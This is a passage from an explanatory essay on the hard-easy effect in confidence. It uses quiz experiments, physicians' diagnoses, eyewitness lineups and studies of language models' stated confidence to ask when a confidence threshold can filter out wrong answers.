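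cov(*d*, *f* − *d*) = cov(*d*, *f*) − var(*d*)

A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so this equals:

sd(*d*) × [sd(*f*) × corr(*d*, *f*) − sd(*d*)]

Standard deviations are never negative. As long as accuracy varies at all, the sign depends on the bracket, and the effect appears exactly when:

sd(*f*) × corr(*d*, *f*) < sd(*d*)

A correlation can't exceed 1. It is therefore enough that mean confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does:

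var(*f*) < var(*d*)

The quiz experiments of the 1970s fit this description, and so does a judge whose confidence is unrelated to the questions. The correlation is then zero, so the bracket is negative whatever confidence the judge reports. Merkle's example of such a judge is an undergraduate who rushes through a 45-minute experiment in three minutes.

To find out how often ordinary judges meet the condition, Merkle used a model of random error much like the one behind the correction for scale ends. For each item, the judge senses its true chance of being right, *t*, and reports *t* plus a random error with variance σ². An answer is either right or wrong, like the toss of a biased coin, so for a given *t* it has a variance of *t*(1 − *t*). Averaged over items, with E for the average, the two variances are proportional to:

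var(*d*): E[*t*(1 − *t*)] + var(*t*)

var(*f*): σ² + var(*t*)

The constant of proportionality is the same for both, because it depends only on the number of items and tests. The term var(*t*) also appears in both and cancels. What remains is a simple test for the hard-easy effect:

σ² < E[*t*(1 − *t*)]

The right-hand side is 0.167 if *t* is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and 0.145 if *t* clusters at the two ends because people mostly either know the answer or guess. Estimates of σ² from real quizzes lie between 0.015 and 0.03, far below either figure. With *t* spread evenly, a judge would need random errors with a standard deviation of about 0.41, on a scale only 0.5 wide, to avoid the hard-easy effect.

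Merkle also ran simulations in which reported confidence had to fall between 0 and 1. The effect appeared in all but 146 of 353,495 simulated datasets. The exceptions all came from tests on which the judge was practically certain about almost every item.

The inequality holds even when σ² is zero, so a judge who reports the exact chance of being right on every item will still show the effect across tests. Suppose such a judge takes many tests of 50 questions, has a 75% chance of being right on each question, and reports 0.75 every time. On about a third of the tests, luck alone will move its score more than six points above or below 75%. When it gets 82% right, it looks underconfident by 0.07, and when it gets 68% right, it looks overconfident by 0.07. This is the same result as in the four imaginary samples, without the assumption that luck comes in steps of 0.05.

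Merkle concludes that the effect can't distinguish good judges from bad ones, since perfect judges and careless ones both show it. That is true of the effect's presence, but its size can still help tell them apart. For the undergraduate who ignores the questions, the slope is −1, because confidence doesn't vary with accuracy. For the perfect judge, the slope depends on how much of the variation in accuracy is luck. Merkle's model draws the items for every test from the same pool, so luck is the only reason one test is harder than another. If the tests really differ in difficulty, with a standard deviation of 10 points, luck gives the perfect judge a slope of about −0.25 on tests of 50 questions and about −0.003 on tests of 5,000. A steep slope on very large tests therefore can't be due to luck in the scores.

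### A judge who can't tell how hard the question is

A judge can also show a hard-easy effect that no amount of data removes, even if it makes no mistake in reasoning. If the judge that slips on a quarter of its reports learns how often its answers at each level are right, it will report 0.825 instead of 0.9 and 0.675 instead of 0.6. It is then perfectly calibrated at both levels, but its mean confidence is 0.79 on easy items, where it is right 90% of the time, and 0.71 on hard items, where it is right 60% of the time. Its overconfidence score has moved further from zero, from −0.075 to about −0.11 on easy items and from +0.075 to about +0.11 on hard ones.

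The judge states the most accurate confidence it can, given only an imperfect sign of whether an item is easy or hard. That confidence is an average over both possibilities, so it is too low for items that are in fact easy and too high for those that are hard. Only better information about difficulty would remove these errors.

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) builds a theory on this idea. Before a quiz, people have an expectation of how well they will do. Afterwards they have an impression of how it went, but they know that impression is unreliable, so their estimate falls between the two. On average, they therefore overestimate their scores on quizzes that were harder than they expected and underestimate them on quizzes that were easier. This happens even if people don't follow the rules of probability exactly, as long as they adjust their expectation part of the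 way towards the evidence.

Moore and Healy tested the theory on 82 people, who each took 18 quizzes of ten questions and estimated their scores before seeing the right answers. Before the quizzes, participants expected to get 5.36 right on average.

| Quiz | Mean score | Mean estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 |

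Moore and Healy set the difficulty of the quizzes in advance, so linear dependency can't explain the pattern. As the theory predicts, people who were less sure of their score underestimated it more on easy quizzes and overestimated it more on hard ones. The participants didn't get better at estimating over the 18 rounds, although they learned their true score after each one. The bottom of the scale may account for some of the overestimation on hard quizzes, though, because someone with a score of 0 or 1 has little room to guess too low.

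These were estimates of a total score, but a filter relies on confidence in single answers, and one can be accurate when the other is not. In Gigerenzer and colleagues' first experiment, students were overconfident by 14 points on single general-knowledge answers, but their estimates of how many of the 50 they had got right were off by only about one on average. On the city pairs, where their confidence in single answers was accurate, they underestimated their total by about nine in every 50. People may therefore know that a set is hard and still fail to lower their confidence in each answer.

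### Which of these causes harm a filter

Luck in test scores does not harm a filter. Suppose a judge has a 75% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly and reports a confidence of 0.75 for all of them. A filter with a threshold of 0.7 keeps every answer, including about 250 wrong ones. A researcher who defines the hard questions as the ones this judge missed will find a retained error rate of 100% on hard questions and 0% on easy ones. This hard-easy effect comes entirely from the sorting, because the missed questions were no harder than the others. On a fresh set of similar questions, nobody could tell in advance which ones the judge would miss.

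The other causes remain when someone measures difficulty independently, for example from other judges' answers or by splitting the data as Klayman's group did. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 accepts 150 labels on easy items from the judge who slips, 10% of them wrong, and 50 on hard items, 40% of them wrong. Without the slips, it would accept no labels on hard items. A psychologist looking for biased reasoning can fairly call this an artefact of random error, but the filter's user still has 20 wrong labels on hard items.

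Misleading questions still affect a filter that has to process them. In the first German experiment, students gave 5,166 answers with complete certainty across the general-knowledge and city questions, and 88.8% of these were right. Together with the separate rates for each set, these figures imply that a filter accepting only answers given with complete certainty would have kept roughly 14% of the general-knowledge answers and 19% of the city answers. About 28% of the general-knowledge answers it kept would have been wrong, compared with 9% of the city answers. A user who had checked the filter on random city pairs would have had no reason to expect three times the error rate on the general-knowledge questions. Average confidence might not have warned them either, since it was 0.73 for both selected and representative questions in the review of 130 samples.

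The cause does matter when repairing the filter. If the judge's slips are independent, the user can ask for its confidence three times and take the majority. The judge in the example would then pass about 31 of the 200 hard items instead of 50, and the wrong answers among them would fall from 20 to about 12. Repetition doesn't help against a misleading cue. Someone who thinks New York is farther north than Rome because its winters are colder will give the same answer each time, with much the same confidence.

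## Physicians and eyewitnesses: human confidence used to decide what to trust

Doctors filter their diagnoses by confidence. A doctor who feels sure starts treatment, while one who has doubts orders another test or asks a colleague. Some medical image classifiers similarly abstain when their confidence is low.

### Easier and harder diagnoses

In a 2013 experiment published in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Meyer and colleagues asked each of 118 general internists to diagnose four written cases, two easier and two harder. They recruited the internists from across the United States through an online community for physicians. Each case was presented in four stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results and a definitive test. After each stage, the physicians listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before seeing the definitive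 result, they also said what further help they would want, such as more tests, a second opinion or reference books.

The physicians got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, with mean confidence ratings of 7.2 and 6.4 out of 10. A rating of 7 may mean "fairly sure" rather than a 70% chance, so any overconfidence score based on these ratings is rough. But whatever the physicians meant by them, the ratings were only slightly lower on the harder cases, where accuracy was about a tenth as high.

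More confident physicians requested fewer additional tests. The physicians requested more reference materials for harder cases, but according to CRICO's *Bold and Wrong*, a podcast featuring study co-author Hardeep Singh, they generally did not seek more tests or consultations.

Suppose the physicians had sought help only when their confidence was below 5. Their mean confidence on the harder cases was 6.4, so at least 28% of their ratings must have been 5 or higher. That minimum assumes that all of those ratings were 10 and the rest were just under 5. Only about 6% of the diagnoses were right, so the physicians would have sought no help for at least 22 wrong diagnoses in every 100 harder cases. If most ratings were close to the mean, they would have sought no help for nearly all 94 wrong diagnoses.

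Two other studies found smaller gaps. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* had interns diagnose easy and difficult cases. *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies* gave 127 physiotherapists an easy, a medium and a difficult case of back pain. In the table, confidence is treated as a probability, and the physiotherapists' most common diagnosis in each case is assumed to be correct.

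| | Share right | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, easier cases | 0.55 | 0.72 | +0.17 |
| Physicians, harder cases | 0.06 | 0.64 | +0.58 |
| Interns, easy cases | 0.65 | 0.63 | −0.02 |
| Interns, difficult cases | 0.40 | 0.54 | +0.14 |
| Physiotherapists, easy case | 0.94 | 0.76 | −0.19 |
| Physiotherapists, medium case | 0.44 | 0.62 | +0.18 |
| Physiotherapists, difficult case | 0.42 | 0.63 | +0.21 |

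All three groups show the hard-easy effect, although a few cases can't represent a whole profession's work. The physicians' very large overconfidence score on the harder cases probably depends heavily on which two cases Meyer and colleagues chose.

The study of interns also tested feedback. On easy cases, confidence accounted for 6% of the variation in accuracy among interns without feedback and 22% among those given information about the cases. On difficult cases, it accounted for 1% with or without feedback.

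*The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* comes closer to testing the rule itself, because the internal medicine residents in the study reported whether they wanted to consult further resources. They did in 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of the cases they got wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant. They wanted help in 63% of cases overall, and together these percentages imply that roughly 44% of all their diagnoses were wrong. If the residents had decided when to seek help, more than a third of cases would have gone unchecked, and about 38% of the diagnoses in those cases would have been wrong, only slightly below the overall rate.

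### Hard cases and high-stakes cases

About the same share of physiotherapists chose the most popular diagnosis in the medium and difficult cases, which suggests the two were about equally hard. That diagnosis was ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, in the medium case and cancer that had spread to the spine in the difficult case. Another 23 of the 127 physiotherapists diagnosed the difficult case as nonspecific low back pain, which would be a far more dangerous mistake if the patient had cancer. Yet mean confidence was almost the same in both cases.

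The stakes of a case are the harm that follows if someone gets it wrong. A sensible rule for seeking help needs to take account of both the stakes and the difficulty. Let *p* be the chance that a diagnosis is right, *C* the cost of acting on a wrong one, and *c* the cost of a second opinion that would catch the mistake. The second opinion is worth having if the expected cost of going without it is higher:

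(1 − *p*) × *C* > *c*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *c*/*C*

If a mistake is five times as bad as having to get a second opinion, the doctor should ask for one whenever *p*, the probability of being right, is below 0.8. If it is a hundred times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.99. A doctor who is 90% sure should go ahead alone in the first case but ask for a second opinion in the second.

The formula requires the doctor's actual chance of being right, but the doctor has only a feeling of confidence. The quiz experiments showed that people can be wrong roughly a fifth of the time when they feel certain. For the most dangerous conditions, it may be safer to require a second opinion no matter how sure the doctor is.

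Confidence can also be too low on easy cases with high stakes. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* (2025), dermatologists with different levels of experience assessed facial lesions that might be melanoma. Their accuracy roughly tracked their difficulty ratings but did not seem to track their confidence. In two of the diagnostic settings, they all diagnosed many of the "easy" lesions correctly, even though some had said they were not confident. They may have been reluctant to call themselves confident because a missed melanoma can kill, in which case their confidence ratings partly reflected the stakes.

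### Trusting a confident witness

Mistakes can also do serious harm when a witness picks a suspect from a police lineup. By 2017, DNA evidence had overturned 350 wrongful convictions in the United States, and in about 70% of them an eyewitness had identified an innocent person.

A typical lineup shows six photographs, one of the suspect and five of "fillers", people the police know are innocent. The witness can pick someone or reject the lineup. In experiments, researchers stage a crime and then show the witnesses a lineup that either includes the culprit or doesn't.

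Wixted and Wells (2017) argue that a witness's highly confident identification of a suspect is "remarkably accurate", provided the police follow good procedure. The lineup must be fair, meaning the suspect doesn't stand out, and it must be the witness's first memory test. The person running it must not influence the choice, and the witness must state their confidence immediately. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) stress that a fair lineup is especially important. Confidence still predicts accuracy in an unfair lineup, but even confident identifications become less accurate.

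Wixted and Wells expect their claim to hold even for witnesses who had a poor view. New Jersey's jury instructions, by contrast, warn that distance raises the risk of a mistaken identification and that confidence is generally an unreliable guide to accuracy.

In *The role of estimator variables in eyewitness identification*, Semmler, Dunn and colleagues (2018) defended the claim by reanalysing a 2008 experiment by Lindsay and colleagues. In that experiment, roughly 1,300 people going about their day agreed to watch a stranger for around ten seconds, from either 4 to 15 metres away or 20 to 50 metres away. Some saw the lineup the next day, the condition closest to what real witnesses experience. Semmler and colleagues counted confidence of 90% or more as high.

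| Witnesses tested a day later | 4–15 m | 20–50 m |
|---|---|---|
| All witnesses | 186 | 192 |
| Picked someone with high confidence | 26 (14%) | 8 (4%) |
| Of these, picked the culprit | 20 | 5 |
| Of these, picked an innocent person | 6 | 3 |
| Estimated accuracy of confident suspect identifications | 97% | 95% |

The accuracy in the last row covers only identifications of a suspect, which is why it seems not to match the counts above it. It leaves out picks of a filler, which the police know at once are mistakes. When the culprit was absent, all six people in the lineup were innocent, but only one of them would be the suspect in a real case, so the estimate counts a sixth of the mistaken picks. At long distance, 5 of 85 witnesses confidently picked the culprit when he was present (5.9%), and 2 of 107 confidently picked someone when he was absent (1.9%, or 0.3% after dividing by six).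 If the culprit is in half of all lineups, the accuracy is 5.9 / (5.9 + 0.3), or 95%.

These figures support Wixted and Wells, with three reservations.

The long-distance estimate is based on very few witnesses. If two more had confidently picked an innocent person when the culprit was absent, the estimate would have dropped to about 90%.

The accuracy of confident suspect identifications also depends on how often the police have the right suspect. If the culprit were in only a fifth of lineups, the same witnesses' confident suspect identifications would be right 89% of the time at short distance and 83% at long distance.

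Finally, much of the filtering comes from the fillers, because a witness who picks one is known to be wrong. Confidence alone did not keep the error rate steady. If every pick counts, as it would for a retained error rate, and the culprit is again in half of all lineups, about 15% of confident picks would be wrong at short distance and 34% at long distance.

Among witnesses who saw the lineup on the same day, confident suspect identifications were 98% accurate at short distance and 90% accurate at long distance. Semmler and colleagues set this result aside because real witnesses seldom see a lineup at the scene, but most of the people in the experiment were in this same-day group.

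Other evidence favours the claim. Palmer and colleagues found in 2013 that confident witnesses were very accurate whether they had seen the person for 5 seconds or 90. *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification* found a strong relationship between confidence and accuracy even after long delays. A study of 348 Houston police lineups estimated that confident identifications were highly accurate, although researchers can't be sure who is guilty in real cases.

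### How a witness could allow for a poor view

Semmler and colleagues explain their result with a model in which each face in the lineup produces a feeling of familiarity. The strength of that feeling varies with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 for innocent people and a higher average, *d*′, for the culprit. The better the witness's memory, the higher *d*′ is. They estimated *d*′ at 1.73 for the short distance and 1.20 for the long one.

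On this theory, witnesses base their confidence on how much more likely a feeling of that strength is to come from the culprit than from an innocent person. For a feeling of strength *x*, this likelihood ratio is:

*L* = exp(*d*′*x* − *d*′²/2)

Solving for *x* gives the strength a witness should require before reporting a given level of confidence:

*x* = ln(*L*) / *d*′ + *d*′/2

Semmler and colleagues estimate that witnesses reported high confidence when the ratio was above about 13.3. To reach that ratio, the feeling of recognition must have a strength of 2.36 at short distance and 2.76 at long distance. A witness with a worse memory should therefore require a stronger feeling before reporting high confidence, even though the culprit's face produces a weaker one.

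If we ignore competition from the other faces, this predicts that about 26% of culprits at short distance and 6% at long distance will pass the high-confidence threshold. The actual shares were 29% and 6%. Innocent faces should also pass less often at long distance, so the accuracy of confident identifications hardly changes. Almost all the harm from the poor view is lower retention, because most witnesses who would have been sure at close range no longer are.

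But witnesses can only do this if they know how much worse their memory is. If they kept the short-distance threshold of 2.36 however badly they had seen the culprit, about 93% of their confident suspect identifications would still be right at a *d*′ of 1.20, but only 68% at a *d*′ of 0.30. These figures assume the culprit is in half of all lineups. Moderate distances are therefore a weak test of whether witnesses adjust, since failing to adjust would reduce their accuracy only slightly.

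### Where confident witnesses stop being accurate

Lockamyeir, Carlson and colleagues showed people videos of a theft filmed from 3, 10 and 20 metres (*The effect of viewing distance on empirical discriminability and the confidence-accuracy relationship*, 2020). In their first experiment, with 438 participants, correct identifications fell from 50% at 3 metres to 24% at 10 metres, and fell again at 20. Confident identifications were highly accurate at 3 metres in both experiments, at 10 metres in only the second, and at 20 metres in neither. In the second experiment, memory for the culprit at 20 metres was very weak (*d*′ of about 0.30).

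Giacona, Lampinen and Anastasi (2021), in *Estimator variables can matter even for high-confidence lineup identifications*, combined several viewing problems to compare very good and very poor conditions in a sample of 2,191 students. Students with a poor view made significantly fewer confident suspect identifications. Giacona and colleagues conclude that viewing conditions can matter even when a witness is confident, and add that the differences are substantial if few suspects are guilty. This fits the arithmetic above, in which the gap between the two distances widened from 2 points to 7 when guilty suspects became rarer.

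*The distance threshold of reliable eyewitness identification* (Nyman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) tested people in live experiments at distances from 5 to 110 metres. High confidence still indicated high accuracy up to 40 metres, but beyond that too few witnesses were highly confident to tell whether this held. Lockamyeir and colleagues object that pooling the results from 5 to 40 metres could hide a decline within that range.

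In *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025) showed 1,055 children and adults a theft through virtual reality headsets, with the two thieves visible for either 6 or 34 seconds. Each participant then saw one lineup that included a thief and one that did not. The longer view did not significantly improve their memory, which was poor throughout, with *d*′ between 0.14 and 0.66. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what happens when everyone finds the task hard than about the difference between hard and easy tasks.

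No adult correctly identified a thief while feeling "very sure", the highest rating on the study's four-point scale, which is close to what the theory predicts. If "very sure" means at least 90% confident, only about 1 culprit in 6,000 should produce a strong enough feeling for that rating, even at the study's best *d*′ of 0.66.

Children behaved differently. Among those aged 5 to 8, 3.3% correctly identified a thief and were very sure. When the thief was absent, an estimated 3.0% identified an innocent suspect and were very sure. That estimate counts only a sixth of the mistakes, so about 18% of these children must have been very sure about an innocent person. Across all the children, confident suspect identifications were about 56% accurate, where chance would be 50%. For those aged 9 to 13, accuracy was about 70%, but this is based on only six correct identifications.

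Moore and colleagues conclude that the claim fails under these conditions. That seems right for the children, but the adults made too few confident identifications to measure how accurate those were. This is also what one would expect from witnesses who knew how little they remembered.

Defenders of the claim accept that it has a limit. In a 2021 reply quoted by Moore and colleagues, Mickes and Wixted write that there is "undoubtedly some low level of discriminability" at which the relationship breaks down. But Moore and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't specify that level. Until someone can specify it in advance, a court can't tell from the theory alone whether a particular witness was above or below it.

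### Can the judge tell that the case is hard?

Adult witnesses usually have some idea of how good their view was. Someone who glimpsed a stranger from across a car park knows the stranger was far away, and can allow for that before seeing any photographs. Molinaro, Charman and Wylie (2021) found in *Pre-Identification Confidence Is Related to Eyewitness Lineup Identification Accuracy* that confidence stated before the lineup was related to accuracy across varied viewing conditions, which suggests that witnesses have this information.

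A physician may not realise that a diagnosis is hard. A rare disease can look like a common one, and a physician who doesn't recognise the rare disease has little reason to doubt a diagnosis of the common one. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* argues that judging one's confidence in a diagnosis takes the same knowledge as making it. If so, the physicians who most need a second opinion are often the least able to tell that they need one.

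Clinicians do have some sense of which cases are difficult, though. The residents found the cases they got wrong more complex than those they got right, yet they were not significantly more likely to want help with them. The physiotherapists rated their difficult case as harder than the medium one, at 55 against 49 out of 100, but were just as confident in it. A hospital could try asking doctors separately how difficult a case seems and how confident they are, and seek a second opinion if either answer raises doubts.

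The two settings differ in other ways that make witnesses look better. Witnesses can decline to pick anyone, while the physicians in Meyer and colleagues' study had to name a diagnosis at every stage. Many mistaken witnesses also pick a filler, who is known to be innocent, so their error is easy to detect. A patient's case has no equivalent check.

Courts have another advantage because they can often establish the viewing distance and lighting without relying on the witness's confidence. They can then give less weight to a confident identification made from far away, whereas a hospital usually learns that a case was hard only after someone has got it wrong.

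## Eleven language models asked to predict lifespans

LifeEval, the main test in Michael and colleagues' study of language models, uses questions whose difficulty is clear to anyone who reads them. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses how old the person will be at death, then states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the true age at death. Getting within 20 years is easy, and getting within 1 year is very hard.

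Eleven models from 2024 and 2025 each answered up to 808 of these questions. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 were reasoning models, which their makers market as working through a problem at length before answering. The other six were chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3.

### One question, worked through

One sample question is about an American man who has lived at least 25 years, with a radius of 5 years. The sample answer is 78, with a confidence of 0.35.

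The true probability comes from a life table, which lists how many of 100,000 newborns would still be alive at each birthday if the death rates of one year continued. If *l*(*x*) is the number alive at age *x*, the chance that a person alive at age *a* dies within *r* years of a guess *k* is:

[*l*(*k* − *r*) − *l*(*k* + *r* + 1)] / *l*(*a*)

In the 2022 edition of the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, 97,963 men reach 25, 64,379 reach 73 and 35,557 reach 84. The guess of 78 is right for every man who dies aged 73 to 83, so its chance of being right is (64,379 − 35,557) / 97,963, or 29.4%. The sample answer is overconfident by nearly six percentage points.

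It is also not the best guess. A 25-year-old man lives to 76 on average, but early deaths pull that average down, and deaths are most common in the mid-eighties. A guess of 85 has a 34.7% chance of being within 5 years of his age at death.

| Radius | Chance that 78 is right | Best guess | Chance that the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.1% | 85 | 9.9% |
| 5 years | 29.4% | 85 | 34.7% |
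| 10 years | 54.7% | 83 | 58.8% |
| 20 years | 85.8% | 77 | 86.0% |

Michael and colleagues define a question's difficulty as 1 minus the chance in the last column. The 5-year question has a difficulty of 0.65, regardless of how any model answers.

### Reasoning models and chat models

At a radius of 1 year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance that their guesses were right was only 9.6%. At 20 years, mean confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. The overconfidence score fell from +0.25 on the hardest questions to −0.12 on the easiest, because the true chance rose by 82 percentage points while confidence rose by 46.

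| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean true chance of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Slope of overconfidence on difficulty | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Correlation of confidence with true chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Confidence values that are multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The two groups guessed ages about equally well, and neither was far below the best possible average of 56.8%. They differed in how well they judged their guesses. A slope of 0.732 means that when a question gets 10 points harder, the overconfidence score rises by about 7 points, because confidence drops by only about 3. The reasoning models' confidence drops by about 8 points.

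The chat models' slope is close to the slope for people in the quiz samples that Juslin and colleagues classed as selected. In those samples, overconfidence rose by 7.2 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy, before any correction for luck or the limits of the scale. Michael and colleagues favour the same kind of explanation for models as for people, that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so responds too little to difficulty.

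Slopes varied widely within both the reasoning and chat groups. Among the reasoning models, they ranged from 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.327 for Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Michael and colleagues class as a chat model, had a slope of only 0.192, while the other five chat models ranged from 0.604 to 0.996.

### Why this is cleaner evidence than a quiz

Merkle's perfect judge showed a hard-easy effect across quizzes because luck made some quizzes look harder than they were. In LifeEval, the score for a guess is the exact probability that it is right, so luck doesn't affect it. The slope would be 0 for a model that always stated this probability as its confidence, and about 1 for a model that guessed well but ignored difficulty when stating its confidence.

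The life table, not the models' answers, determines how difficult each question is. The questions differ only in age, sex and radius, and nobody chose them for being misleading. This removes most of the problems that made the quiz data hard to interpret.

The limits of the scale could still explain part of the overconfidence at the smallest radius, but random errors would have to be very large to raise an average from 9.6% to 34.2%.

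A more serious concern is that some models may have memorised the life table, which is public. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the reasoning that accompanied each answer for signs of this. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and half of those from GPT-o3, but in none from GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 3. Memorisation might therefore explain part of the reasoning models' advantage.

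When Michael and colleagues kept only the answers with no signs of memorisation, the average slopes were 0.197 and 0.728, almost the same as before. But this left only 35 to 45 answers for each of the three models with the most evidence of memorisation. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a better test because it had 692 such answers. Its slope on those was 0.177, so a model can respond well to difficulty without reproducing the table from memory.

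LifeEval also tests a narrow skill. To state a good confidence, a model has to estimate how widely ages at death vary. On a trivia question, it would have to estimate the limits of its own knowledge, and the wording wouldn't show how hard the question was.

### What a threshold would have kept

We can't tell from mean confidence how many answers a filter would keep. With a mean of 80.5% at a radius of 20 years, a threshold of 0.8 could keep anywhere from 3% of the answers to all of them. At 1 year, where the mean is 34.2%, it could keep anywhere from none to 43%. We would need the individual confidence values to calculate retention and the error rate among retained answers.

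Claude Haiku 3 is a partial exception. Its slope of 0.996 implies that its confidence hardly changed with difficulty, so its confidence must have averaged about 0.80 even at a radius of 1 year. A threshold of 0.7 would then have kept at least a third of its answers to the hardest questions. Most of those answers would have been wrong, since about nine in ten guesses at that radius were wrong across all the models.

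Rounding makes thresholds harder to set. Four of the chat models gave only multiples of 5%, so thresholds of 0.81 and 0.84 would keep the same answers. If many answers have a confidence of exactly 0.80, the results could depend heavily on whether the filter keeps answers "above 0.8" or "at least 0.8". A model that rounds can still respond to difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4 rounded 98.8% of the time and had less than half the average slope of the chat models.

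### Five other question sets

The same eleven models also worked through five existing question sets. The figures below are averages of the results for each model.

| Question set | Share right | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science trivia) | 0.96 | 0.91 | −0.05 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 0.94 | 0.82 | −0.12 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 0.82 | 0.92 | +0.10 |
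| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 0.59 | 0.84 | +0.25 |
| HaluEval (judging supplied answers) | 0.52 | 0.69 | +0.17 |

In HaluEval, models judged answers that someone else had written, and 0.52 is the share of those answers that were true. Over all the question sets, Michael and colleagues report a mean confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. That nine-point gap depends on the mix of questions. If the study had used only SciQ and SAT-EN, the models would have appeared underconfident.

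The logic puzzles show that difficulty depends on the model. GPT-4o got 36% of them right with a mean confidence of 86%, making it overconfident by 50 points, while GPT-o3 got 97% right with a mean confidence of 82%, making it underconfident by 15. Gemini 2.5 Flash also got 97% right, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4 each got less than half right. The division into reasoning and chat models therefore doesn't match how well the models reasoned on this test.

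Some of these models' averages are extreme enough to limit what a filter could achieve. Llama-3.1-70B got 38% of the puzzles right with a mean confidence of 90%. A threshold of 0.8 would have kept at least 48% of its answers, and at least a fifth of those would have been wrong. If the filter had kept everything, 62% would have been wrong.

### Asking for confidence without the answer

Answering a question may itself raise confidence. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They used school and college physics, chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and expert questions in the same subjects from GPQA.

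Xu and colleagues showed a model ten questions and asked how many it could answer correctly. They asked for the answers in a separate prompt. They call this method answer-free confidence estimation. Researchers usually ask a model for its answer and its confidence together.

The calibration error in the table is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy when the results are grouped into bands by confidence. The figures are averages over the three models.

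| Questions | Share right | Calibration error, usual method | Calibration error, asked separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| School and college biology | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| School and college physics and chemistry | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Expert questions, all three subjects | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

Asking separately made a large difference on hard questions but made calibration worse on the easiest ones. For Llama-3-70B on college biology, the error rose from 1.4 to 17.1 points. With 90% of the answers right, overconfidence can account for at most 10 of those points, so the rest must be underconfidence.

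Xu and colleagues say that the method reduced GPT-4o's average error by 58.4%, but the errors they list for each subject show that this was Claude 3 Sonnet's reduction. GPT-4o's average error fell by about 43%.

For a filter, it matters whether the method changes the ranking of answers or only lowers confidence everywhere. GPT-4o's confidence became more responsive to difficulty, but Llama's and Claude's stayed fairly flat. The method as tested also produces only one estimate for every ten questions, so a user could discard a whole batch that looked hard but couldn't pick out the weak answers within it.

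Asking about totals doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Xu and colleagues also had models answer ten questions and then estimate how many they had got right. On the expert physics questions, Llama-3-70B's error was 46 points when it answered first and 17 when it estimated without answering. People seem to do better at the same task, since the estimates of Moore and Healy's participants dropped almost as steeply from easy to hard quizzes as their real scores did. This is only a loose comparison because the questions were different.

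Xu and colleagues also found that a model stated higher confidence when told to answer as an expert than as a layman, although its accuracy was about the same. Changing the prompt could therefore change how many answers pass a fixed confidence threshold without making them more reliable.

Newer models don't always benefit from stating their confidence first. *Beyond Calibration: Temporal LLM Confidence Assessment Across Languages and Local Settings* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after solving each problem. The confidence they stated afterward was often better. On logic problems, however, Claude's calibration error rose from 0.34 before solving to 0.47 after. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one also fell, from 77% to about 70%, which would make a confidence filter less effective.

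### Problems that look easy

The economics-exam experiment in *Wrong and More Confident* suggests that it is risky for a filter to use models' difficulty ratings when their stated confidence is unreliable. In the experiment, 38 models received 60 graduate problems, each in a clean version and a version with a red herring, an irrelevant passage that left the correct answer unchanged. In separate prompts, the models rated how hard each problem was without solving it.

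The red herring reduced accuracy by about 12 points overall. Accuracy dropped by 17.6 points (from 66.6% to 49.0%) on the problems that a model had rated easiest, and by 6.1 points (from 38.1% to 32.0%) on those it had rated hardest.

Part of this difference arises because a red herring can't lower a score that is already zero. In the hardest-rated group, 42% of model-problem pairs produced no right answers even on the clean version, compared with 14% in the easiest-rated group. Without those pairs, the trend is about a quarter weaker and only marginally significant.

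Even so, the drop matters to anyone who filters by rated difficulty. Keeping only the problems in the two easier-rated groups, which make up 55% of the total, reduces the error rate from 40% to 33% on clean problems but only from 53% to 49% on problems with red herrings. The models also rated the problems with red herrings slightly easier than the clean ones, by 0.18 points on a ten-point scale, although that difference could be due to chance.

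These ratings measure difficulty rather than the probability of being right, so they can't be used to calculate overconfidence. They do show why LifeEval may be a lenient test. A radius of 1 year makes it obvious that a question is hard, but a red herring can make a problem harder without making it look harder.

### Has the effect gone away in newer models?

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 questions from many academic fields, which its organisers chose to be hard for language models. Scale Labs calculates calibration error on it from the models' stated confidence, using a root-mean-square average that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

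| Model (results from February 2026) | Share right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
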